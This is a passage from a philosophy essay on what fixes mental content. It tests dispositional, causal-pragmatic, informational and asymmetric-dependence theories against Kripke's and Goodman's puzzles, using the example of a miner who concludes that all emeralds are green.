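The natural reply to the first two objections is to idealise, and say that she means plus if she would give the sum when rested and attentive, with unlimited time and enough extra brain to hold the numbers. Kripke objects that if we imagine only more life and more brain, nobody knows what she would say, since a person with a vastly enlarged brain might do anything. He adds that if we also stipulate that she would answer in accordance with what she meant, we get the right result only by assuming that she meant something, which is what the sceptic has challenged.

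A more careful reply to finitude divides the task into steps. To add on paper, she only has to add two digits and a possible carry, write down the result and move one column to the left. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 such column sums, and she can do all of them, even when the whole sum is beyond her. The sceptic will still ask what makes it true that she should treat the three-billionth column like the others instead of stopping and writing "5". The reply also does not help with the miner, who does not judge the colour of a distant stone by such steps.

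In his 2020 defence of dispositions, Jared Warren tries to specify the right conditions without mentioning what the speaker means. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg 2025) describes his three requirements. A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. A disposition is *general* if she gives the response in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant class. A judgement is *stable* if the proportion of different answers approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts. On this account, she means addition if her disposition to give the sum is general and stable over normal situations, so an occasional slip when she is tired does not count against her meaning addition.

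Each requirement relies on an assumption that the sceptic may reject. For example, one needs an account of what counts as "interfering". A person answers differently without oxygen than with it, yet we do not say that oxygen interferes with her thinking. Warren appeals to the conditions in which her cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which included oxygen. Berg is not sure that this is persuasive, but does not pursue the point. If it works, however, the speaker's dispositions are not enough to fix what she means, because which dispositions matter depends on history. Ruth Millikan, who gives selection a much larger role, has her own answer to Kripke.

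Generality requires a way to sort situations into classes. In Berg's example, someone nearly always uses "bank" for a financial institution but occasionally uses it for the side of a river, and we do not want to call the second use a misuse. So we have to separate the two uses before we ask what she says in most cases of each. But the sceptic can also separate her uses of "+", putting the occasion when she said "5" in a class of its own, where "+" meant quus and she was right. In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane similarly criticises dispositional theories for relying on an unexplained notion of repeating the same type of sign.

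Berg objects to stability using "temporal quaddition", which means treating "+" as quus on attempts whose number is prime (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and as plus on all others. Suppose a speaker answers "125" every time she is asked for 68 + 57. Her answer conflicts with temporal quaddition on prime-numbered attempts, where the correct answer would be "5". But primes make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100, 16.8 per cent of those up to 1,000 and about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million, and the proportion tends to zero. The proportion of her answers that conflict with temporal quaddition therefore also tends to zero, so she satisfies the stability requirement for both temporal quaddition and plus.

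Warren could reply that the number of the attempt is irrelevant because the meaning of "+" does not change between attempts. Most people would agree, but Warren would then be assuming that answering "125" every time is going on in the same way and that answering by the primes is not. Berg concludes that dispositional theories presuppose standards of correctness that they were supposed to explain.

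Berg's cases do not prove this of every dispositional theory, but they weaken the position of a theorist who has promised to answer the sceptic using dispositions alone. A theorist who is also allowed to assume that some ways of continuing are objectively more alike than others can dismiss the division by primes, but then needs an account of that likeness.

### Which hypothesis to accept, and which she has accepted

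Goodman's sceptic and Kripke's both produce a rival that agrees with every past case. Goodman assumes that the miner understands both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue", and asks which one her evidence supports, and so which she should accept. Kripke asks what makes it true that she has accepted one rather than the other.

The two problems differ in what is unknown about the 10 remaining emeralds. In Goodman's problem, the meaning of "green" is settled but the colours of the 10 stones are unknown. Each might be green or not, which leaves 1,024 possibilities. For Kripke's problem, suppose that we know the colours of all 210 stones. Her concept is true of the 200 stones to which she has applied it, but it might be true of any selection from the other 10, including none or all, so it has 1,024 possible extensions. Digging up the 10 stones would solve Goodman's problem for these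 emeralds, but it would not help with Kripke's.

It is at least sensible to reply to Goodman that the miner should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Kripke considers the same reply to his own sceptic and rejects it, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what she meant only if there is already a fact about what she meant.

A solution to either problem could therefore leave the other unsolved. Someone might come to believe, because of a dream, that all emeralds are grue. A good theory of content must imply that he believes this, even though a good theory of evidence implies that he should not. So a theory of content cannot simply assign to each thinker the hypothesis that the evidence favours.

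## The causal-pragmatic account of belief

If evidence does not determine what someone believes, something else must. In *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker (1984) explained belief by two connections between a believer and the world: what the belief disposes her to do, and what would cause her to have it under good conditions. This causal-pragmatic account, as he called it, aims to explain in naturalistic terms how physical beings can have beliefs and desires, without assuming that they think in an inner language.

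### Looking forward and looking back

In the forward-looking half of the account, Stalnaker defines belief and desire together in terms of action, as Stanley explains in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. Someone who believes that *p* is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy her desires if *p*, and everything else she believes, were true. Someone who desires that *p* is disposed to do things that would tend to bring *p* about if her beliefs were true. Suppose the miner wants a green stone for a ring and believes that the stone in the left-hand drawer is green. She opens that drawer, which will get her what she wants if the stone is green.

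The backward-looking half is about causes. Stalnaker holds that a belief indicates something about the world, much as the rings of a tree indicate its age. A person believes that *p* because she is in a state that meets two requirements:

1. When conditions are optimal, she is in the state only if *p*.
2. When conditions are optimal, either *p* or something that entails *p* is the reason she is in it.

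The second requirement excludes facts that merely accompany the state. If the miner's assistant always recorded her judgements, she would judge a stone green only if he was about to write "green" in the ledger, but what he was about to write would not be the cause of her judgement. The words "something that entails *p*" allow the cause to be more specific than the content. For example, she can believe that there is a stone in the box because there is an emerald in it.

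Tying content to optimal conditions also allows for false beliefs. If Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat at dusk, the fox causes a state that only cats would cause in good light, so she falsely believes that there is a cat in front of her. Van Rooy (1997), in *Attitudes and Changing Contexts*, treats false beliefs as deviations from a norm. A state's content depends on what normally causes it, even if something else caused it this time. Optimal conditions include the thinker's surroundings, such as the light, and the proper working of whatever inside her produces the state.

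Stalnaker treats content as a function from possible worlds to truth values, so two sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds have the same content. "All emeralds are valley-green" and "The valley's emeralds are green" therefore express the same belief. The scope and property questions then become a single question about which possible worlds make the miner's belief true.

### Success semantics

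Some philosophers have tried to explain content using only the forward-looking half of the account, the link between belief and action. In 1927 Ramsey imagined a chicken that refuses to eat a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. He suggested that we can say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous because its behaviour is useful if and only if they are poisonous. In 1990 and 1991 J. T. Whyte developed this idea into a theory called success semantics. On this theory, the truth condition of a belief is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief causes, in combination with any desire, will fulfil that desire.

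Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, describes someone who wants exactly one desk in his room and turns down a friend's offer of another. Refusing gets him what he wants if there is already a desk in his room, so he believes that there is one. However, a single true belief rarely guarantees success, since he would still fail if he were wrong about which room was his. Shojaeenejad therefore adopts Bence Nanay's suggestion that a true belief makes success more probable, whether or not the agent's other beliefs are accurate.

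Success semantics may also be circular. It explains what someone believes by what would fulfil his desires, but the natural way to explain what he desires is by what his actions would bring about if his beliefs were true. Whyte responded by starting with basic desires, whose contents he explained without mentioning beliefs. Roughly, a basic desire is for whatever both removes the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to its removal. But if someone desires chocolate, a convincing imitation could do both. Shojaeenejad replies that the theorist should start with desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, and work up from these to more complex beliefs and desires.

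Some philosophers doubt that the rest of the construction works. Chandler objects that Whyte never accounts for what would fulfil the non-basic desires. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that later revisions by Nanay and by Dokic and Engel also fail to solve the theory's problems. Stalnaker's account does better on this point, because its backward-looking half specifies what a belief state indicates without mentioning desires.

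### Buying a stone that nobody has seen

Let *t* again be the start of 2100. A dealer offers the miner an emerald that nobody has ever seen, still sealed in its rock. The terms of sale forbid opening the rock before 2101. She wants to leave a green stone to her great-grandchildren. She will buy the emerald if she believes that all emeralds are green, but if she believes that all emeralds are grue, she will expect a blue stone and refuse. The delay is essential because the two beliefs lead to different actions only when the actions concern stones that stay unexamined until *t*.

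Suppose she buys it. This seems to show that she believes emeralds are green, but only if we assume that she wants a green stone. The table shows what she would do for each combination of belief and desire, given that a stone first examined in 2101 is grue only if it is blue.

| What she believes | She wants a green stone | She wants a grue stone |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | buys | refuses |
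| All emeralds are grue | refuses | buys |

Two of the four combinations explain the purchase equally well. David Lewis made the general point in a 1986 passage that van Rooy quotes. We can start with the reasonable system of beliefs and desires that a person actually has, twist the beliefs into something bizarre, and then twist the desires to compensate. The twisted system will fit her behaviour exactly as well as the original.

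Further observations of the miner do not help, because the interpreter can accommodate them in the same way. If she pays less for blue stones, the interpreter can say that she dislikes bleen ones. If she asks the dealer for something "green", he can say that she uses the word to mean grue. These desires are absurd, but the forward-looking definition does not restrict what an agent can desire.

Whyte's account of basic desires helps somewhat here. If the miner were alive in 2101 and opened the rock, a green stone would probably satisfy her and a blue one would not, which is evidence that she wanted green. But a piece of green glass might also satisfy her if she mistook it for an emerald. A wish to leave something to one's great-grandchildren is also unlikely to be a basic desire, so what would fulfil it depends on the part of Whyte's theory that Chandler found missing.

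Van Rooy concludes that fit with behaviour is not enough to determine content, and that a theory must also consider how beliefs depend on the world. Stalnaker defended a purely pragmatic account in 1972 and later added the causal half.

### What the miner's state indicates

Stalnaker's two requirements usually hold for many propositions at once. If the miner is in a state only when every emerald is green, she is also in it only when the valley's emeralds are green, and anything that entails the wider claim also entails the narrower one. Stalnaker can accept this because his view of content implies that people believe everything their beliefs entail. Stanley thinks this implication conflicts badly with common sense. The answer to the scope question depends on the strongest proposition that her state indicates.

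The 200 green stones put the miner into a certain state. Suppose the valley's emeralds are green but all other emeralds are blue. The 200 stones are still green, so they put her into the same state, even though it is now false that all emeralds are green.

1. If her state has the content that all emeralds are green, then under optimal conditions she is in it only if all emeralds are green.
2. Where only the valley's emeralds are green, she is in the same state although not all emeralds are green.
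3. So either conditions there are not optimal, or her state has some weaker content.

Joan's mistaking the fox for a cat was easy to explain, because the light was bad. But the miner works in daylight, has good eyes and handles each stone carefully. The only source of error is the colour of stones thousands of miles away, which have no effect on her.

One might reply that her sample was poor and should have included emeralds from every continent, which would deal with this case but not with the general difficulty. However many emeralds she examines before 2100, she would be in the same state if all the remaining ones were blue. Only examining every emerald would exclude this possibility, and if optimal conditions required that, nobody would ever be in them. A defender of Stalnaker's account has at least three other replies.

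#### Counting uniformity among the optimal conditions

The theorist can say that conditions are optimal only if emeralds everywhere are alike in colour. This excludes the world in which only the valley's emeralds are green. Under optimal conditions, if the 200 stones are green then the rest are too, so the miner's state occurs only if all emeralds are green. The same reasoning applies to a single green stone, so the account correctly implies that the tourist who generalises from one emerald also believes that all emeralds are green, even though his belief is rash.

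The theorist could instead have counted conditions as optimal only if emeralds are all grue or all bleen. The 200 stones are grue, so under these conditions the miner's state occurs only if all emeralds are grue. Each kind of uniformity gives her a definite belief about every emerald, and Stalnaker's definition does not determine which kind the theorist should use.

The theorist might appeal to the actual world to settle which conditions are optimal, since van Rooy's account treats this as a contingent matter. When we use the word "water", we talk about H₂O because H₂O is what normally has the familiar properties of water in our actual surroundings. Similarly, if all emeralds are in fact green, they are uniform in colour and not uniformly grue. Colour uniformity would then be the normal condition, and the miner would believe that all emeralds are green.

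This makes the content of her belief depend on whether the generalisation is true. If emeralds outside the valley were blue, colour uniformity would not be among the actual conditions, and the same stones would give her a weaker, true belief. She could therefore never believe the wide generalisation falsely.

Van Rooy adds that the alternatives we treat as relevant vary with the conversation. A jeweller who takes for granted that emeralds have a single colour can say that the miner's state indicates the colour of all of them. A geologist comparing regions will say it indicates only the colour of the valley's emeralds. This may well describe how people talk about beliefs. But if the relevant alternatives depend on what the speaker takes for granted, the theorist has explained the miner's belief by appealing to the speaker's own beliefs.

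#### Settling for a local content

A different reply is to accept that the miner's state indicates only something about the valley. No stone from elsewhere helped to cause that state, so perhaps the state is not about such stones. Her belief would then be true in the world where all emeralds outside the valley are blue.

But the same reasoning applies within the valley. Most of the valley's emeralds are still underground and had no more effect on her than emeralds on another continent, so she would be in the same state if the buried ones were blue. Without an assumption of uniformity, the strongest proposition that her state is guaranteed to indicate is that the 200 stones she examined are green, which is a record of her observations and not a generalisation.

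A local content also doesn't explain her purchase of the foreign stone. If the theorist adds a separate belief that emeralds elsewhere are like those in the valley, he would have to explain its content too, because it is a general belief about stones that have never affected her.

#### Laws and mineral structure as causes

The most promising reply relies on the words "something that entails *p*". The miner is in her state because 200 stones are green, and emeralds usually get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium. Suppose there is a law that any mineral with the composition of emerald is green. The law entails that all emeralds are green. It also helps to explain why her 200 stones are green, and so why she is in her state. She is therefore in that state because of something that entails the generalisation, even though no distant stone has affected her.

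*Inference to the Best Explanation* gives a simpler case of the same pattern, concerning knowledge. Mary learns that Mr Havit owns a Ford. His owning it in the past is responsible for her evidence and partly responsible for his owning it now. So her belief and the present fact have a common cause, although the fact did not cause the belief. The composition of emeralds is likewise responsible for the colour of both the stones the miner has seen and those she has not. Stalnaker also requires the common cause to entail what is believed. Havit's past ownership does not entail that he still owns the car, since he could have sold it yesterday, but if the law about emeralds holds, every emerald must be green.

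This reply treats green and grue differently. The chemistry of a stone does not depend on whether anyone examines it before 2100, so no ordinary law makes emeralds grue. If there are emeralds that nobody will examine before 2100, the law that makes emeralds green also entails that not all emeralds are grue. The theorist therefore has a cause that supports the generalisation that emeralds are green but not the generalisation that they are grue. Colour uniformity alone did not provide such a cause.

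The reply depends on what laws are. Some philosophers think that a law is only a regularity, so the law about emeralds is just the fact that each emerald is green. On that view, if the law caused the miner's state, then the fact that all emeralds are green caused it, although most emeralds had no effect on her. Each stone's composition causes its colour, but that entails nothing about other stones. So the theorist must hold either that laws are more than regularities or that Stalnaker's "because" covers non-causal explanations.

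It also risks giving the miner too much knowledge of chemistry. Suppose a law about chromium explains her state, and conditions are optimal only when that law holds. Then, under optimal conditions, she is in the state only if the law holds and because it does. On Stalnaker's definition she would believe the law, even if she had never heard of chromium. The theorist can avoid this by allowing conditions to be optimal both in possible worlds where chromium colours the stones and in worlds where something else does. All that these worlds have in common is that some feature of emeralds makes them green, so she would believe only that emeralds have some such feature.

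That content resembles the generic claim more than the strict universal, because a law about composition specifies only the colour emeralds have if nothing interferes. The burnt stone therefore does not refute it.

Many generalisations, however, are not based on a law. The miner may see 30 of the foreman's 40 hammers, all with red handles, and conclude that all his hammers have red handles. No law connects being the foreman's hammer with having a red handle. If the foreman painted them all on one afternoon, a single decision explains both the handles she saw and those she did not. But if he bought them one at a time and they just happened to be red, nothing that caused her belief entails that the other 10 are red, even though she still seems to believe that they are.

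### Using both halves together

According to Stalnaker, beliefs get their content from their causal connections with the world, and they count as beliefs because they combine with desires to guide action. Tree rings indicate a tree's age, but the tree has no beliefs about its age, because its rings do not play this role in guiding what it does.

This division works fairly well for the property question. If laws can be causes, the miner's state indicates that emeralds are green, so the causal half of the account excludes the belief that they are grue. Her purchase then fits only one of the two combinations of belief and desire that explained it before, because someone who believes that emeralds are green and buys the sealed stone must want a green one and not a grue one.

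The scope question is harder. A more cautious colleague of the miner might examine the same 200 stones and conclude only that the valley's emeralds are green, with no opinion about the rest. The same law explains why the stones are green, and so helps to explain his state as well as the miner's. If conditions are optimal only when such a law holds, then under optimal conditions he too is in his state only if all emeralds are green, and because of something that entails that they are. The causal half of the account would therefore assign him the same belief as the miner.

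The obvious difference between the miner and the colleague is in what they do. Both pass over blue stones at the local market, but only the miner will pay the price of a green stone for an unseen one from another continent. This is a good reason to count a lawful uniformity of colour among the optimal conditions for her state but not for his. A theorist who reasons this way, however, is using action to help fix content, whereas on Stalnaker's account causes fix it.

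He could accept this and look for an assignment of beliefs and desires that satisfies both the causal and the pragmatic halves of the account. But he then has to say how to weigh them when they conflict. Someone might interpret the colleague as believing that all emeralds are green but disliking foreign stones. That interpretation fits the colleague's refusal to buy, and it also fits the simple causal story on which the colleague and the miner are in states with the same content.

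### Doing without intentional terms

Even if the two halves together assign the right content, Stalnaker must be able to state them naturalistically. Stanley quotes two tests that Barry Loewer set for theories of this kind in 1987. First, the theory must assign the beliefs that everyday psychology assigns. Second, it must describe, without referring to other beliefs or to meanings, the belief states, the information they carry and the conditions under which they carry it.

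Hartry Field objects that Stalnaker's contents are too coarse-grained. Suppose someone who knows little mathematics is offered $1,000 for a map that cannot be coloured with four colours under the usual rules. He will act very differently than if he were offered the money for trisecting a 60-degree angle with a straight edge and compass. We want to explain this by saying that he has different desires in the two cases. But both tasks are impossible, so on Stalnaker's view the two desires have the same content.

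Stalnaker could separate the two desires by counting what the person *takes* to be possible, but he refuses because that would bring an intentional notion into the explanation. He usually responds to such examples by saying that the person lacks information about what certain words express. Even when a truth is necessary, it is contingent that a given sentence expresses it. Stanley replies that this reinterpretation is reasonable only if there is already a strong argument for coarse-grained contents, and that Field's example undermines Stalnaker's argument from the role of belief in action. The dispute matters less for the miner, because it is contingent whether all emeralds are green, only the valley's are, or all are grue, and each generalisation is true in some possible world where the others are false.

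Boghossian, who includes Stalnaker among his targets in *Naturalizing Content*, argues that no optimal conditions exclude every unwanted cause. He imagines a liquid that differs in kind from water but behaves differently only in gravity so strong that no human could survive it. Any conditions we could be in that let water cause a thought of water would let this liquid cause one too. The theory then implies that our concept of water also covers this liquid, but it seems not to. Similarly, there might be a mineral that no human could ever distinguish from emerald, and the theory would imply that the miner's belief covers it too.

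Jerry Fodor replies by adding a condition about actual history, so that a thought is about a kind of thing only if things of that kind have caused it. If the other liquid exists only on Pluto, it has never caused a thought of water. Boghossian answers that this condition makes it hard to explain how people can have a simple concept of unicorns, which have never caused anything. He also points out that our rivers might contain traces of the other liquid. It would then sometimes cause thoughts of water, but it would still be an impurity and not water.

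The property that the sceptic offered in place of grue belongs to green things the miner could be shown and to blue things she could not be shown. A condition about actual history does not exclude this property, because all her stones have had it. The theorist has a better reply: the property does not figure in any law, so it cannot be what causes her state. Boghossian himself says that theories of this kind must already assume an objective difference between properties that can enter into laws and properties that cannot. This reply does not exclude the imaginary mineral, which is a genuine kind that does figure in laws. Boghossian's argument therefore threatens the miner's concept of emerald more than her concept of green.

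Loewer raises a different objection, that optimal conditions for most beliefs involve other beliefs. Someone who thinks that the earth is 6,000 years old will not reliably form true beliefs about the age of a fossil, even in good light. Similarly, if the miner thought that the valley's rock stained its emeralds green, 200 green stones would not lead her to expect green emeralds elsewhere. The conditions for her state must therefore include the absence of that belief, but under Loewer's second test the theorist cannot say so.

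Boghossian argues that, in any case, the theorist could not list all the beliefs to be excluded. Someone might see a currawong, another Australian bird, and decide it is a magpie because he thinks there are no currawongs in Australia. Someone else might reach the same conclusion because he believes whatever the Pope says and the Pope has called this bird a magpie. Almost any belief can combine with others to produce such a mistake, so nobody can list everything that optimal conditions must exclude. A theorist who hopes that some physical description excludes all these beliefs must check that it does. This requires knowing which physical states are the troublesome beliefs, which is part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

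A defender can reply that a condition may exist even if nobody can verify that it does what the theory requires. Boghossian admits this, but thinks there would then be no point in constructing the theory. That seems too strong, because scientists accept many generalisations that hold only if nothing interferes, although they cannot list every possible interference. Boghossian allows the causal theorist laws of this kind for the sake of argument. The comparison with science is limited, though. A chemist can usually describe in chemical terms whatever disturbs a reaction, but if the miner's opinion about the rock disturbs her inference, the natural description of the disturbance is that she believes something false.

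Fodor tried to avoid optimal conditions. On his theory, a thought of cows is about cows even though cats sometimes cause it, because cats would not cause it if cows didn't, whereas cows would still cause it if cats didn't. Boghossian replies that this still commits Fodor to a possible world in which only cows cause the thought. Fodor must also be able to say, in purely physical terms, that this world is closer to ours than any world in which only something else causes it. For example, a slight change to our noses might let us detect a lookalike of water by its smell, while detecting water infallibly might require much larger changes. A world in which only the lookalike causes thoughts of water could then be closer to ours than any world in which only water does.

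Van Rooy defends Stalnaker's approach more modestly. He is not sure that it can give a fully naturalistic account, but he thinks it explains mysterious notions such as content in terms of less puzzling ones. On this view, Loewer's fossil example shows that the account is not a complete reduction, but not that it is useless. A theorist who still wants a reduction could identify the relevant conditions by when they occurred, for example while the thinker was learning the concept, instead of trying to list everything that they exclude.

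## Fixing concepts in a learning period and combining them

A theorist can avoid defining optimal conditions by saying that a concept gets its content while the thinker is learning it. Fred Dretske proposed this in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). If he is right, the 200 stones don't have to give the miner's belief its content by themselves. She learned the concepts of emerald and green earlier, and she may be able to combine them into a thought about every emerald.

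### Training and information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information in terms of probability. Let *r* be a signal and *k* be what the receiver already knows. Then *r* carries the information that a thing is F if and only if:

- given *r* and *k*, the probability that the thing is F is 1;
- given *k* alone, that probability is less than 1.

This is a strict standard. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the ball is probably red, but the draw does not carry the information that it is red. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer that reads 72°F in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be equally warm, because it would give the same reading even if the second room were colder.

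A signal can carry the information that there is a bird overhead only if there is one, yet a person can falsely believe that there is. Dretske uses training to explain the difference. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects her answers until some type of state in her head responds consistently to birds. Each occurrence of that state then carries the information that the thing in view is a bird, and this gives the type its content. If an airplane later produces a state of this type, the child falsely believes that it is a bird. Similarly, blue ink on a map still means water where the mapmaker has mistakenly put it on dry land.

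Every sample that carries the information that it is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen, so a child who learns "water" might seem to have learned a concept of oxygen. Dretske replies that we can test her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she does not call them water, she had not learned to respond to the presence of oxygen. On his view, her concept depends on which properties of the samples caused her positive responses in training, and new samples help us identify those properties.

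### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that training does not make error possible in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his objection with the example of a learner who mistakes a fox for a dog. The argument has six steps when applied to the child and the airplane.

1. The content of the child's concept is the information that its tokens carried during training.
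2. That information depends on laws, and so on what would have caused a token during training as well as on what did.
3. If an airplane had flown over on the last day of training, it would have caused a token.
4. So, even during training, a token did not make it certain that the thing in view was a bird.
5. At most, it made it certain that the thing was a bird or an airplane.
6. So the content of the concept is "bird or airplane", and the child who later applies it to an airplane is right.

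Step 3 is plausible because the child makes this mistake soon after the training ends, and she need not have changed in between. Dretske can't easily reject step 2, because he relies on the same idea to distinguish water from oxygen. If the child's reaction to rust shows what she learned, her reaction to an airplane should too.

One reply is that the teacher would have corrected her, and she would then have learned to exclude airplanes. But if airplanes are excluded because the teacher meant to teach the concept of a bird, the theorist has explained the child's concept by the teacher's intentions, which already have content. Learning without a teacher avoids this problem because nobody has to intend the lesson. A child who eats berries, for example, may learn from their taste which ones to leave alone. However, the taste corrects her only about berries that taste different.

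Fodor also objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops and ordinary use begins. Children use words both correctly and incorrectly for years, and adults still accept correction. Dretske himself allows that a concept may be refined over time. If somebody corrects the child about the airplane, her mistake could count as part of her training rather than as a false belief.

Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, similarly concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show that misrepresentation is possible under the laws of nature. The same laws hold during training and afterwards. If only birds could cause the child's state while she was learning, the theorist must say what has changed to let an airplane cause it later. If nothing has changed, an airplane could have caused it all along.

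Dretske has a further reply, because he does not count every logical possibility when he calculates probabilities. A voltmeter carries information about voltage even though its spring might break, since we treat the condition of the spring as fixed. He calls such background facts "channel conditions", and admits that our choice of which facts to treat this way is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. He could therefore treat the absence of airplanes as a fixed fact about the training. A token during training would then make it certain that the child was looking at a bird, and her later mistake would be possible because airplanes are now around.

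### A learner trained only on green things

Let *t* again be the start of 2100. The miner learned "green" as a child, when adults showed her leaves, bottles and scraps of cloth and corrected her if she called a blue one green. All this happened before *t*, so every green sample was also grue and every blue sample was also bleen. A teacher who wanted her to learn "grue" would have corrected her on the same occasions.

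Suppose we defend Dretske against the airplane objection by treating the circumstances of training, including the date, as fixed. A thing examined before 2100 is green if and only if it is grue. Each token in training therefore carried the information that the sample was grue just as certainly as the information that it was green. This equivalence follows from the definition of grue, so Dretske can't dismiss it as a coincidence, as he could if all the spheres in a room happened to be plastic.

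We could instead count what the child would have done with other samples. She would have called a green leaf green even if nobody had examined it before 2101. Such a leaf is not grue, so this rules out grue. But we would then also have to count the blue stones that she would call green by lamplight, so the dispositional theory's problem with error returns.

To exclude both grue and the lamplit stones, the theorist has to hold the lighting fixed while letting the date vary. He can't justify this by saying that lamplight leads her to give the wrong answer, because her answer can be wrong only if she already has the concept of green.

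Dretske's remark about causes gives him a better reason to let the date vary. Light from the leaves caused the child's responses, and a green leaf would send the same light to her eyes whether or not anyone had examined it before 2100, so the date made no difference to the process. If the properties that caused her responses fix her concept, green is a much better candidate than grue.

This depends on facts about the child that her training record does not contain. Imagine two machines that drop green glass into one bin and blue glass into another. One of them has a hidden clock that will make it swap the bins in 2100 for any glass that nobody has examined by then. Both machines could go through the same training without making a mistake. Any difference in what they represent would come from how they work inside.

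Patrick Suppes, in *Learning and Projectibility*, claims that the artificial problems of grue do not arise for learning that nobody can accurately describe in words, such as that of other animals. That seems right about the learner's choice between hypotheses. A pigeon that has learned to peck green discs never weighs "green" against "grue". But someone who says the pigeon represents the disc as green still has to explain why that is the right description, and the pigeon's lack of words does not help to explain this.

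### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and later revised, dispenses with the learning period. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a concept is about Xs if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause tokens of the concept.
2. If anything else causes tokens of it, this is only because Xs do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which connection came first.

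Blue stones by lamplight make the miner think of green because they reflect much the same light as green stones do. If green things no longer had this effect on her, the lamplit stones would not have it either. But if someone changed the lamps so that blue stones looked blue, green things would still make her think of green. So her concept is of green, and she is mistaken about the lamplit stones. The third condition covers odd histories. For example, if someone first learned to apply her concept of a dog by watching foxes, it would not follow that she has a concept of foxes.

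The second condition may be too demanding. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a suitably placed electrode could probably trigger whatever happens in the miner's brain when she thinks of green. It would do so even if green things had no effect on her, so its effect does not depend on theirs in the required way. One could reply that Fodor offers only a sufficient condition for content, and that some imaginable thinker meeting it is enough. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues instead that we must check whether the relevant laws show the required dependence in actual cases.

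Grue fails the first condition. Every grue thing that has made the miner think of green was green, but a blue stone first dug up in 2101 is also grue, and it would not make her think of green. So it is not a law that grue things cause tokens of her concept, and we don't need to consider what depends on what.

The sceptic's replacement for grue is harder to exclude. This property belongs to green things that she could be shown and to blue things that she could not. We cannot use a blue stone to show that this property fails the first condition, because any stone that could affect her has the property only if it is green. The second condition does not exclude it either, because if green things stopped making her think of green, things with this property would too, and vice versa.

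Jade raises the same problem. At one time, nobody could distinguish its two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, by chemical tests. If either had then stopped causing thoughts of jade, the other would have stopped too, so neither met Fodor's second condition. Similarly, if the rival property could appear in laws, the miner's concept would not be about green.

Fodor must therefore reply, as Stalnaker's defender does, that this property does not figure in laws. He is willing to say this, and Boghossian quotes him as holding that "it's bedrock that the world contains properties and their nomic relations", where "nomic" means lawful. Asymmetric dependence then helps explain why applying the concept to lamplit stones is a mistake, but the assumption about laws is what excludes the rivals to green.

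### Putting the parts together

Even if Fodor's theory is right about the concept of green, it does not apply directly to the belief that all emeralds are green. No stone or collection of stones the miner has come across is related to that whole thought in the way a green leaf is related to her concept of green. Fodor therefore gives a causal theory only of the simplest symbols in an inner language of thought, and the contents of longer thoughts depend on how those symbols combine.

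We have an independent reason to expect thoughts to combine in this way. Robert Cummins observed that a finite brain can contain only finitely many basic representations, although there is no limit in principle to how many different thoughts people can have. The miner can think that all emeralds are green, that all emeralds in the third drawer are green, and so on, without separate training for each thought.

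Suppose that "emerald" applies to emeralds everywhere, that "green" applies to green things everywhere, and that "all" makes a thought true if and only if the second concept applies to everything the first applies to. Then the miner's thought is true if and only if every emerald is green. Her thought can have this truth condition even if she could think it when some emeralds weren't green, and even if no distant stone affects her.

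This solves several problems with Stalnaker's account. The tourist who saw one emerald can have the same belief as the miner, however weak his evidence, because he has combined the same concepts. The miner can also believe that all the foreman's hammers have red handles, even if the foreman bought them one at a time and no law or decision made them all alike. Her cautious colleague, who has seen the same 200 stones, can have a different belief from hers because his thought contains the further concept of being from the valley.

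The theorist must now explain what makes it true that the colleague's thought contains this further part and the miner's does not. He can say that the colleague checks where a stone came from before forming any expectation about its colour. But this is evidence of the thought's structure, and a full theory must say what it is for a thought to have one structure rather than another. Stalnaker had hoped to explain belief without assuming any inner language.

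The scope question also arises for the concept of emerald. The miner learned it in the valley, so perhaps it applies only to the valley's stones. Boghossian describes Kripke and Hilary Putnam's view that a natural kind word works as if someone had pointed to some samples and said that the word names the kind to which all or most of them belong. "Emerald" would then cover any stone of that kind anywhere, even if one or two of the original samples were green glass.

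Boghossian offers this only as a description of how such words behave. We still need to explain what makes the miner's word name a kind of stone rather than just the stones of that kind in her valley. Her willingness to call an emerald from elsewhere an emerald is part of the answer, but whether two stones are of the same kind must also not depend on how she sorts them.

### What fixes "all"

Causal theories do little to explain the concept "all". Green things can cause thoughts of green, but there is no "all" for the miner to encounter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of causal theories usually accept this limit and suggest that logical concepts get their content in some other way, perhaps from their role in inference.

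Christopher Peacocke developed an answer of this sort. In *Thoughts* (1986) he explained universal contents by the commitments of a person who judges them. Someone who judges that all emeralds are green is committed, for each emerald, to its being green. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), where he also objects that teleosemantics gives such beliefs too weak a content, he describes what a thinker must do to possess a concept. For a logical concept, she must find certain inferences compelling because of their form, without having worked them out from anything more basic. For "all", a central inference would be:

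- All emeralds are green.
- This stone is an emerald.
- So this stone is green.

The content of "all" is then whatever makes such inferences preserve truth. This condition alone allows contents that are too strong, because "All minerals are green" would support the same conclusion about the stone. The natural remedy is to choose the weakest content that guarantees every conclusion she is committed to.

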